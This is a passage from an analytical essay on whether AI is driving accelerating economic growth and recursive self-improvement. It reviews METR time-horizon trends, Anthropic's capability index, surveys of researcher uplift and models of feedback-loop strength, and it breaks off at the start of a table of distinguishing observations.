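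Jones and Tonetti tested their model on American history. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, and that most productivity growth has come from moving tasks from people to machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth from then until 2023, even with machines improving at their historical rate. The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to identify which tasks firms had automated, a measurement they call "heroic".

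Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. They call even this explosion "notably slow". But Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in their fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, a rate that doubles the economy in less than six years. The blogger expects firms to automate tasks sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume, and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

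The numbers are also still changing. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes an earlier draft in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey thinks economists and AI optimists disagree mainly because of bottlenecks.

Weak links make growth slow at the beginning but can make it very fast at the end. Suppose firms automate 1% of all tasks each year, machines do unlimited amounts of every automated task, and people move to whatever is left. With σ at 0.5, output grows like this:

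| Share of tasks automated | Time taken | Increase in output | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 50% | 50 years | 4-fold | 2.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 40 years | 25-fold | 8.4% |
| 90% to 99% | 9 years | 100-fold | 67% |

Real machines have limits, so the actual path would be less extreme. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds the same pattern in simulations where full automation multiplies output by 100 in total. The paper calls slow automation one of the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth, but argues that it is unlikely to prevent such growth, because automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks. That conclusion holds only if machines can do the final tasks and people let them. Nobody can tell from the slow early decades whether either condition will be met, because those decades look much the same whether or not an explosion follows.

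Weak links can limit how much AI adds to economic growth, but they do not protect people from harm in the same way. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain that depends on all of them. A system that is superhuman at software engineering might add little to economic growth and still help someone hack the financial system.

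### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) defined an economic singularity as a point after which advances in computing and AI sharply accelerate growth. To check whether one was approaching, he looked for changes that should come with it, including faster productivity growth, more income going to the owners of capital, and more of that capital consisting of computers and software. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

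The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates three of his six tests every month and adds other indicators. *Tracking the economic singularity* gave these readings for the three on 1 July 2026, with two measures of information capital:

| Indicator | What had happened | The lab's rating as evidence of transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity growth (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) | No break from recent levels | Neutral |
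| Capital's share of income | Still rising on its long-term trend | Strong |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Back to the levels of the early 2000s | Mild |
| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | Still rising on its long-term trend | Strong |

The lab rated six of its 12 indicators neutral, four mild and two strong, and saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. The "strong" ratings are weaker evidence than they sound because the lab compares each indicator with what would have been likely if its trend had flattened in 2010. An indicator that keeps rising as it did before modern AI can therefore get the top rating. Capital's share of income was rising long before ChatGPT, so its continued rise is compatible with a singularity but also with the earlier trend continuing as usual.

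Most of the 12 would respond only after AI had spread widely, so an intelligence explosion inside one company could be well under way before any of them moved. Real interest rates might respond earlier, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. The lab measures real rates with the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. In July that yield was elevated but not clearly outside its historical range, which suggests either that bond investors did not expect explosive growth within the decade or that few of them had thought about it.

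## Is capability jumping, climbing steadily or levelling off?

An intelligence explosion would probably show up in tests of AI models long before it showed up in interest rates or productivity. But the best models now pass most of the tasks researchers have prepared, so it is getting harder to tell how much better each new model is.

### Jumps measured in years

A discontinuity is progress far ahead of the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to make the extra progress. If the record for some technology rises by 2 units a year and a new machine beats the expected record by 100 units, the discontinuity is 50 years.

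In *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in nearly 40 technological trends. Ten events had each moved at least one trend forward by more than a century of progress at its previous rate. The most extreme was the atomic bomb, which increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress. Others included the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a material, discovered in 1987, that superconducts at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. Huge jumps do happen, but probably less often than these figures suggest, because AI Impacts looked especially at trends where people already suspected one.

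Whether progress looks like a jump depends heavily on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar when the atomic bomb arrived. An AI model could also show a jump on one test but not on another.

### Three curves that start alike

Suppose capability starts at 1 and follows one of three curves, where t is time in years. The exponential doubles every year. The S-curve, 200/(1 + 199 × 2^(−t)), levels off at 200. The runaway curve, (1 − 0.064t)^(−10), becomes infinite after about 15.6 years.

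| Year (t) | S-curve | Exponential | Runaway curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 28 | 32 | 47 |
| 8 | 113 | 256 | About 1,300 |
| 10 | 168 | 1,024 | About 27,000 |

The three curves stay within 10% of one another for three years. Even in the fifth year the highest is only 1.7 times the lowest, and AI measurements are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Someone with data this noisy could easily fit an exponential to any of the curves.

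### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, then averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
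2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the task length at which the chance of success is 50% (the 50% time horizon), and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes, with an 80% chance of success on 25-minute tasks. From those two figures, k is about 0.8, which implies a 26% chance of success on a task that takes a person eight hours.

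The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks. METR times people who are new to each task, so an experienced employee might finish similar work much sooner.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every 196 days (interval 162 to 223 on the original tasks), or grew about 3.6-fold a year. Since 2023 it had doubled every 131 days (interval 107 to 161), or grown almost sevenfold a year. Poleg reports that METR's fit with results up to April 2026 gives doubling times of 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, so growth had not slowed.

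| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer here than in METR's first estimate, mainly because METR changed the tasks. In a November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The doubling time is less affected because an error that doubles every horizon doesn't change the growth rate. But if METR timed better programmers on the harder tasks, the growth rate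 would be wrong too.

Part of the speed-up since 2023 may come from measuring progress by how long tasks take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models crossed that easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the measure probably exaggerates their progress in those two years. This can't explain the later rise from one hour to 12 in under a year. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon were only five hours, the bottom of its estimated range, the horizon would have doubled about every 150 days.

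METR found that an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a runaway curve. METR does not fit S-curves, because tiny differences in the early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The evidence against a runaway curve is specific to METR's measure, which uses a fixed 50% success rate. People often fail at long tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing the models with human success rates instead. A runaway curve has better support on that measure, but the data on human failures are too weak to establish a curve that heads for infinity. METR gives those data little weight because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

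### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little to set an upper bound. The interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate therefore reaches 66 hours, and the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

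In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements, estimated its time horizon at about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. Longer tasks are hard to add because each human attempt at a 40-hour task takes a specialist a week.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's newest tests, which date from 20 November. Some capabilities were still rising exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker wherever the work needed judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

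The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects more simply, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50% success rate is a low bar. METR replies that the horizon for 80% success has followed a very similar trend. It is much shorter, though, at about four hours for Mythos Preview.

Horizons are even shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's own research. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% for tasks needing four to eight. A rough fit of METR's kind of curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which would be a doubling every five months.

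Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam is right that nobody should read the METR chart as a list of jobs AI can take over. But performance on tests and on real work can both improve rapidly despite a large gap between them, and OpenAI's figures at least doubled in seven months.

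### Many tests on one scale

A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, gets round this by combining many benchmarks. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a, then chooses the values that best fit all the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

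The index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose a is 1, an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a newer model scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and the newest model scores 60% on the hard one. The formula places the newer model 2.2 units above the old one and the newest model 1.8 units above the newer one, so the newest is 4 units above the old one. Epoch AI then rescales the units for convenience.

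The index's units are arbitrary, so a straight line on it does not mean that usefulness grows by equal steps. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points, which would make a straight line on the index roughly exponential growth in time horizons. Forecasters have used such conversions since METR began to run out of long tasks. Naam quotes one estimate that the strongest models can now manage tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate is extrapolated from other tests, so it can't confirm that the old relationship still holds for tasks that long.

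### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from public and internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. For years, Anthropic's scores rose in a nearly straight line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, at about 153 points and Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, at about 161. At the earlier rate, an eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

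Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its scores, one before a chosen break and one after it. The result depends on where the break goes:

| Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The later break puts the whole acceleration into two months, and very few models determine the new slope. It also fits the scores read from the graph poorly, since a rise of eight points in two months is 48 points a year, about three times the old rate. The ratio of 1.86 uses more data and is safer, though Anthropic chose both breaks after seeing the jump.

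The jump was a small discontinuity. The old trend would have added 2.6 points in those two months, so Mythos Preview was about 5.4 points, or four months, ahead of trend. Anthropic later put it 5.8 points, or five months, above a slightly flatter line. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of decades and centuries, but that is an extremely high bar in a field that moves this fast. A few jumps the size of Mythos Preview's in one year would make a very large difference.

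Mythos Preview's jump in capability may be partly due to its larger size. A leak described a new tier of models larger than the Opus line, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pre-training. His guess at the training compute, about 10^27 operations, is roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend, but Anthropic's earlier models may have been below that trend. Anthropic attributes the jump to human research done without significant help from AI, and has kept the details secret.

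If model size caused the jump, the line should step up once and then continue at its old slope, whereas permanently faster research would keep it steeper. Claude Opus 4.7 was back on the old line, as one would expect of a smaller model, but it was announced only nine days after Mythos Preview, too soon to show whether Mythos Preview had helped Anthropic's researchers.

Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the later public models alone could still fit a single step in April followed by the old pace, but the unreleased ones don't. The unreleased models finished training between July and October, and METR saw the results during an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, with these models included, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did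 before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This is the best evidence of a lasting change of slope, but it comes from one company. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later speed-up look bigger. Outsiders also can't check all of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence METR found most informative.

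### Earlier reports of a wall

Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. He has since stressed that he was writing about the limits of pure scaling, meaning larger networks and more data. He thinks many recent gains come from adding other tools, such as programs that run and check code. He may be right about how these gains were made, but anyone predicting what AI can do has to count them too.

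The most credible report of a plateau came in November 2024. In *OpenAI and others seek new path to smarter AI as current methods hit limitations*, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. OpenAI had already previewed o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, so a new source of progress took over almost as soon as pre-training weakened. By Lee's account, the full version of o1, released in December, could do 40-minute tasks, compared with four-minute tasks for GPT-4.

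In spring 2025, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked METR's trend in *The latest AI scaling graph*, arguing that the time a task takes people is a poor measure of its difficulty for a machine. They also ridiculed a prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest tasks longer than an hour. They were probably right about that, since in March 2026 OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. But METR's trend continued and became steeper.

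GPT-5 prompted another round of doubt in August 2025. On the forum LessWrong, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had a 25-minute horizon at 80% success. A reader called this strong evidence against the forecast in *AI 2027* of a four-hour horizon by the end of the year, and could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon in 2025. Mythos Preview reached about four hours in April 2026, roughly four months later than forecast.

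Forecasters who expected rapid progress have also been too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes predictions for 2026 that its author, who now works at METR, made on 14 January. By the following month, the author found those about software engineering much too conservative.

This record is a good reason to distrust claims that progress has hit a limit, but it doesn't prove that a replacement will always be ready. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the fast pace since 2024 will fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by raising the share to 50%. After that, the amount can grow little faster than the company's total training compute. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the slowdown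 had not appeared in METR's tests or Anthropic's index by November 2026.

### What growing compute contributes

All these trends come from years in which companies spent more and more on computing. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that training compute is growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If capability rises by the same amount each time the product of the two doubles, compute accounts for about 60% of the rise, or between 47% and 70% given the uncertainty about how fast algorithms are improving.

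On that assumption, an index rising by 15.7 points a year would rise by only about 6.4 if training runs stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate. Algorithmic progress might also slow, because researchers use the extra compute for experiments too. A steady climb could occur even with returns to research effort well below 1, but it would then slow once spending levelled off. That is why Tadepalli subtracted the contribution of training compute from the time-horizon trend.

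Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR found Anthropic was using more computing power, but that this had not caused the acceleration. If training runs were already expanding at the same rate before October 2025, compute can drive much of the growth in capability without explaining why that growth became faster. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This conflicts less with METR's finding than it appears to, because spending also buys staff, data and chips for experiments, none of which count as training compute.

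## How much AI already speeds up AI research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code to the company's software each day as in 2024. But Anthropic's models did not improve eight times as fast. Engineers do more than write code, research needs chips as well as people, and some progress comes simply from larger training runs. Claims about how much AI helps can therefore refer to four different quantities:

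- The share of code that AI writes. It can reach 80% without any gain in output, if people spend all the time they save on checking the code.
- Researcher uplift, which is how many times more work researchers get done with AI than without it.
- The speed of research, which is how fast a company finds better algorithms and training methods.
- The speed of AI progress, which is how fast the best models improve for any reason.

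### What eight times as much code is worth

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used the increase in Anthropic's code to estimate how much AI had raised its researchers' output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest version of his model, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

If AI lets researchers produce eight times as much code, their total output rises by a similar amount however well code can replace other research work. If the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, researchers who can code faster will spend more of their time on other work. AI would then have to make them 23 times faster at coding for them to produce eight times as much code, and their output would rise 2.75-fold. If σ is 2, they will spend more of their time coding,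 so a 4.8-fold gain in coding speed would be enough, and their output would rise 2.91-fold.

The code count is less reliable than the model. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. If AI lengthened Anthropic's code by the same factor, the amount of useful code rose only 4.4-fold and uplift was about 2. Researchers may also produce code they don't need because AI has made writing it quick and fun. But if AI made the rest of their work 1.3 times faster, the estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

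Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a way to get from researcher uplift to AI progress. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, was responding to a poll that Anthropic took in March 2026. The median of 130 research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Redwood's method amounts to two formulas:

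speed of research = uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45

speed of AI progress = 2/3 × speed of research + 1/3

Every quantity is a multiple of its value without AI assistance. AI assistance doesn't give a company more chips for experiments, so the compute term stays at 1. The second formula assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and a third from larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't change.

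| Starting point | Researcher uplift | Speed of research | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood's best guess for Mythos Preview | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Eight times the code, adjusted for wordiness | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Eight times the code, unadjusted | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic staff's median estimate | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The formulas are educated guesses. Redwood considers exponents on uplift from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which means a fourfold uplift would make AI progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. The growth rates in the *International AI Safety Report* suggest that algorithms account for about 40% of progress rather than two-thirds, which would lower the last figure in the table to about 1.5. The first formula sets σ between researchers and compute at 1. If σ is lower, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, large gains in uplift would speed up research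 even less.

Anthropic once estimated that AI assistance would double the pace of its progress only if uplift were about ten times what it had observed. Taken literally, that means a 40-fold uplift, whereas Redwood's formulas give 5.3-fold. Anthropic treats a doubling as a threshold for dangerous acceleration. If Redwood is right, a company that believed it needed a 40-fold uplift could cross that threshold long before it expected to.

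### Why people overestimate their own gains

The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. They had little experience with the tools, and the models of 2026 are much better. METR has been unable to repeat the measurement properly, because by 2026 too many developers were unwilling to work without AI.

Between February and April 2026, METR instead surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them. The median respondent said that the tasks they did with AI would have taken three times as long without it. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

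The gap arises because people take on different work once AI makes it quick. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on an experiment and uses AI in the other ten to build charts that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 120 hours, so the researcher is three times as fast. But if the charts are worth no more than ten hours on the experiment, the week has produced no more value than 40 hours on the experiment would have.

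Such work is hard to value, as an example from Anthropic shows. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were clearly useful, but it would be wrong to count them as four years of saved labour, because Anthropic lists them as work that would not otherwise have happened.

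Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The sample was also not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

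Anthropic's early surveys, for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, each had fewer than 20 respondents. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of the survey in the company's February risk report, and thought it provided little evidence about overall risk. The March poll was better. It surveyed 130 people and asked about projects that staff would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded the charts in the example above. Anthropic still expects that the true uplift was somewhat less than fourfold.

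### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, though another copy of Claude graded the results.

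Anthropic also tested research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second Claude, which could see how the work turned out, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's answer better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The test favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly. The improvement between models is more informative, since both were tested on the same moments.

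By autumn, Claude was said to "lead" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, a figure from a list by the critic Nathan Calvin that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If AI did 26% of research tasks alone and didn't help with the rest, Tadepalli's ceiling formula would limit the gain in research capacity to about 2.2-fold. The gain could be larger because AI also helps with many of the tasks that people lead, but the tasks AI leads may be the less important ones.

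OpenAI published similar data on 6 September. By mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. Agents across the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. Researchers were also writing code faster and running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025.

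These figures mostly measure activity. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over the same period, which could explain some of the extra experiments. OpenAI believes agents are speeding up its research meaningfully but says the overall pace probably won't rise as fast as these figures. Its most persuasive evidence may be that attendance fell at the office hours several teams held to help researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

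Google DeepMind directly examined the speed of progress and found no significant change. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

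A month later, the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He meant that AI helps people build its successors. The two statements may be compatible, because AI could be supplying the extra effort needed to keep progress steady as research gets harder. Kavukcuoglu's remark is therefore weak evidence of acceleration unless DeepMind's index has also started to rise faster.

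### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR started by measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving, rather than by looking at code, and then looked for the cause.

Anthropic invited METR to do the work. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff studied benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They also saw internal surveys and interviewed about 15 key employees.

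Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, so a year's gains would previously have taken about two years. After considering the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about other kinds of work.

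METR thinks AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and staff interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

One possible cause is a change in how companies train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. But the first reasoning models came out in 2024, so they don't easily explain the further acceleration that began a year later. Another possible cause, as Naam argues, is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.

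Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Redwood's formulas imply that a 12-fold increase in productivity makes AI progress 2.9 times as fast, well above METR's central estimate.

The formulas can also be used to estimate uplift from the speed of progress. If AI assistance caused the whole doubling, uplift would have to be about 5.3. If it caused only half of the increase, making progress 1.5 times as fast, an uplift of about 2.8 would be enough, which is what Kwa's simplest model gives. On these assumptions, Anthropic's staff overestimated their gains by a factor of roughly two to four, but AI still had a substantial effect.

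METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Zvi points out that Anthropic made extensive cuts, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could publish its conclusion that it had seen no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but not its reasons. METR added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, so this is one of its least certain findings.

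Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions force the public to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR acknowledges this and adds that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations.

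There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and it reached a stronger conclusion than Anthropic had published. In August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident in this assessment than before because its tests were becoming too easy. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report, along with a private version, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

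Anthropic staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than working on its own, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Progress can double in speed without becoming a runaway process. Naam (2026) argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, but he thinks that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* appeared in September, before METR's assessment.

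The growth equation gives one way to express the strength of the loop:

loop strength = r × e

Here r is the returns to research effort, and e is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more efficient. If the strength is 0.2, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.2%, then 0.04% and so on, for a total of 1.25%. If the strength is 1 or more, the successive gains never shrink. Naam's claim corresponds to a strength between 0.1 and 0.2.

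Other people's data allow a rough check of this. In METR's survey, the median worker estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. By Redwood's formula, that increase would speed up research by about 27%. In a typical year, better algorithms and larger training runs together are equivalent to about 15 times as much training compute. This makes e about 0.09 (log 1.27 / log 15).

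Data on Anthropic's code output give a higher figure. Kwa notes that code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. In his simplest model, this means uplift rose from 1.6 to 2.8, which would speed up research by about 38% in half a year.

The table combines these figures with two of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for language models, 0.96 and 1.89.

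| Evidence | e | Loop strength | How many times too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | 0.09 | 0.08–0.17 | 6 to 12 |
| Anthropic's code, late 2025 to spring 2026 | 0.24 | 0.23–0.45 | 2 to 4 |

The survey supports Naam's figure, but most of its respondents worked outside the leading AI companies. The code suggests that the loop at Anthropic was already much stronger, although the result would be exaggerated if the code had become wordier. Neither row shows a loop that could sustain itself.

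METR's assessment also points to a stronger feedback loop than Naam's. If other inputs kept growing steadily, a loop with a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would eventually make progress only 11% to 25% faster than without feedback. If AI has made Anthropic's progress at least 1.5 times as fast, the same reasoning gives a strength of at least a third. However, a sudden increase in AI's usefulness can temporarily speed up progress by more than a weak loop could sustain, and AI's usefulness at Anthropic has grown very suddenly. Several more years at the faster pace would be much better evidence against Naam than one year.

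Naam's figure is limited mainly because it describes the current loop, in which people still do much of the work. As AI takes over more research, e should rise. If AI did all the research and the supply of chips didn't limit experiments, e would be 1 and the loop's strength would equal r. For that loop to be five to ten times too weak, r would have to be between 0.1 and 0.2. The published central estimates range from 0.83 to 1.89, and only the most pessimistic of the efficiency figures that Tadepalli considered gives returns as low as 0.1.

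But chips would probably be an obstacle. Redwood's formula gives researchers an exponent of 0.55, so with a fixed supply of compute for experiments, e could not rise above 0.55 even if AI did all the work. If r were 0.96, a fully automated loop would then have a strength of about 0.53, roughly half of what it would need. If r were 1.89, its strength would be about 1.04, which is barely enough.

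## Which observations would tell the two futures apart

A year of unusually fast AI progress could be the start of an intelligence explosion, a shift to a faster but steady pace, or the last steep stretch before a plateau. An observation helps distinguish these futures only if it is much more likely in one than in the others. A new record on a coding benchmark is of little use, because all sides expect more records for at least a while.

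| Observation | Explosion | Steady progress | Plateau | Who can see it | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
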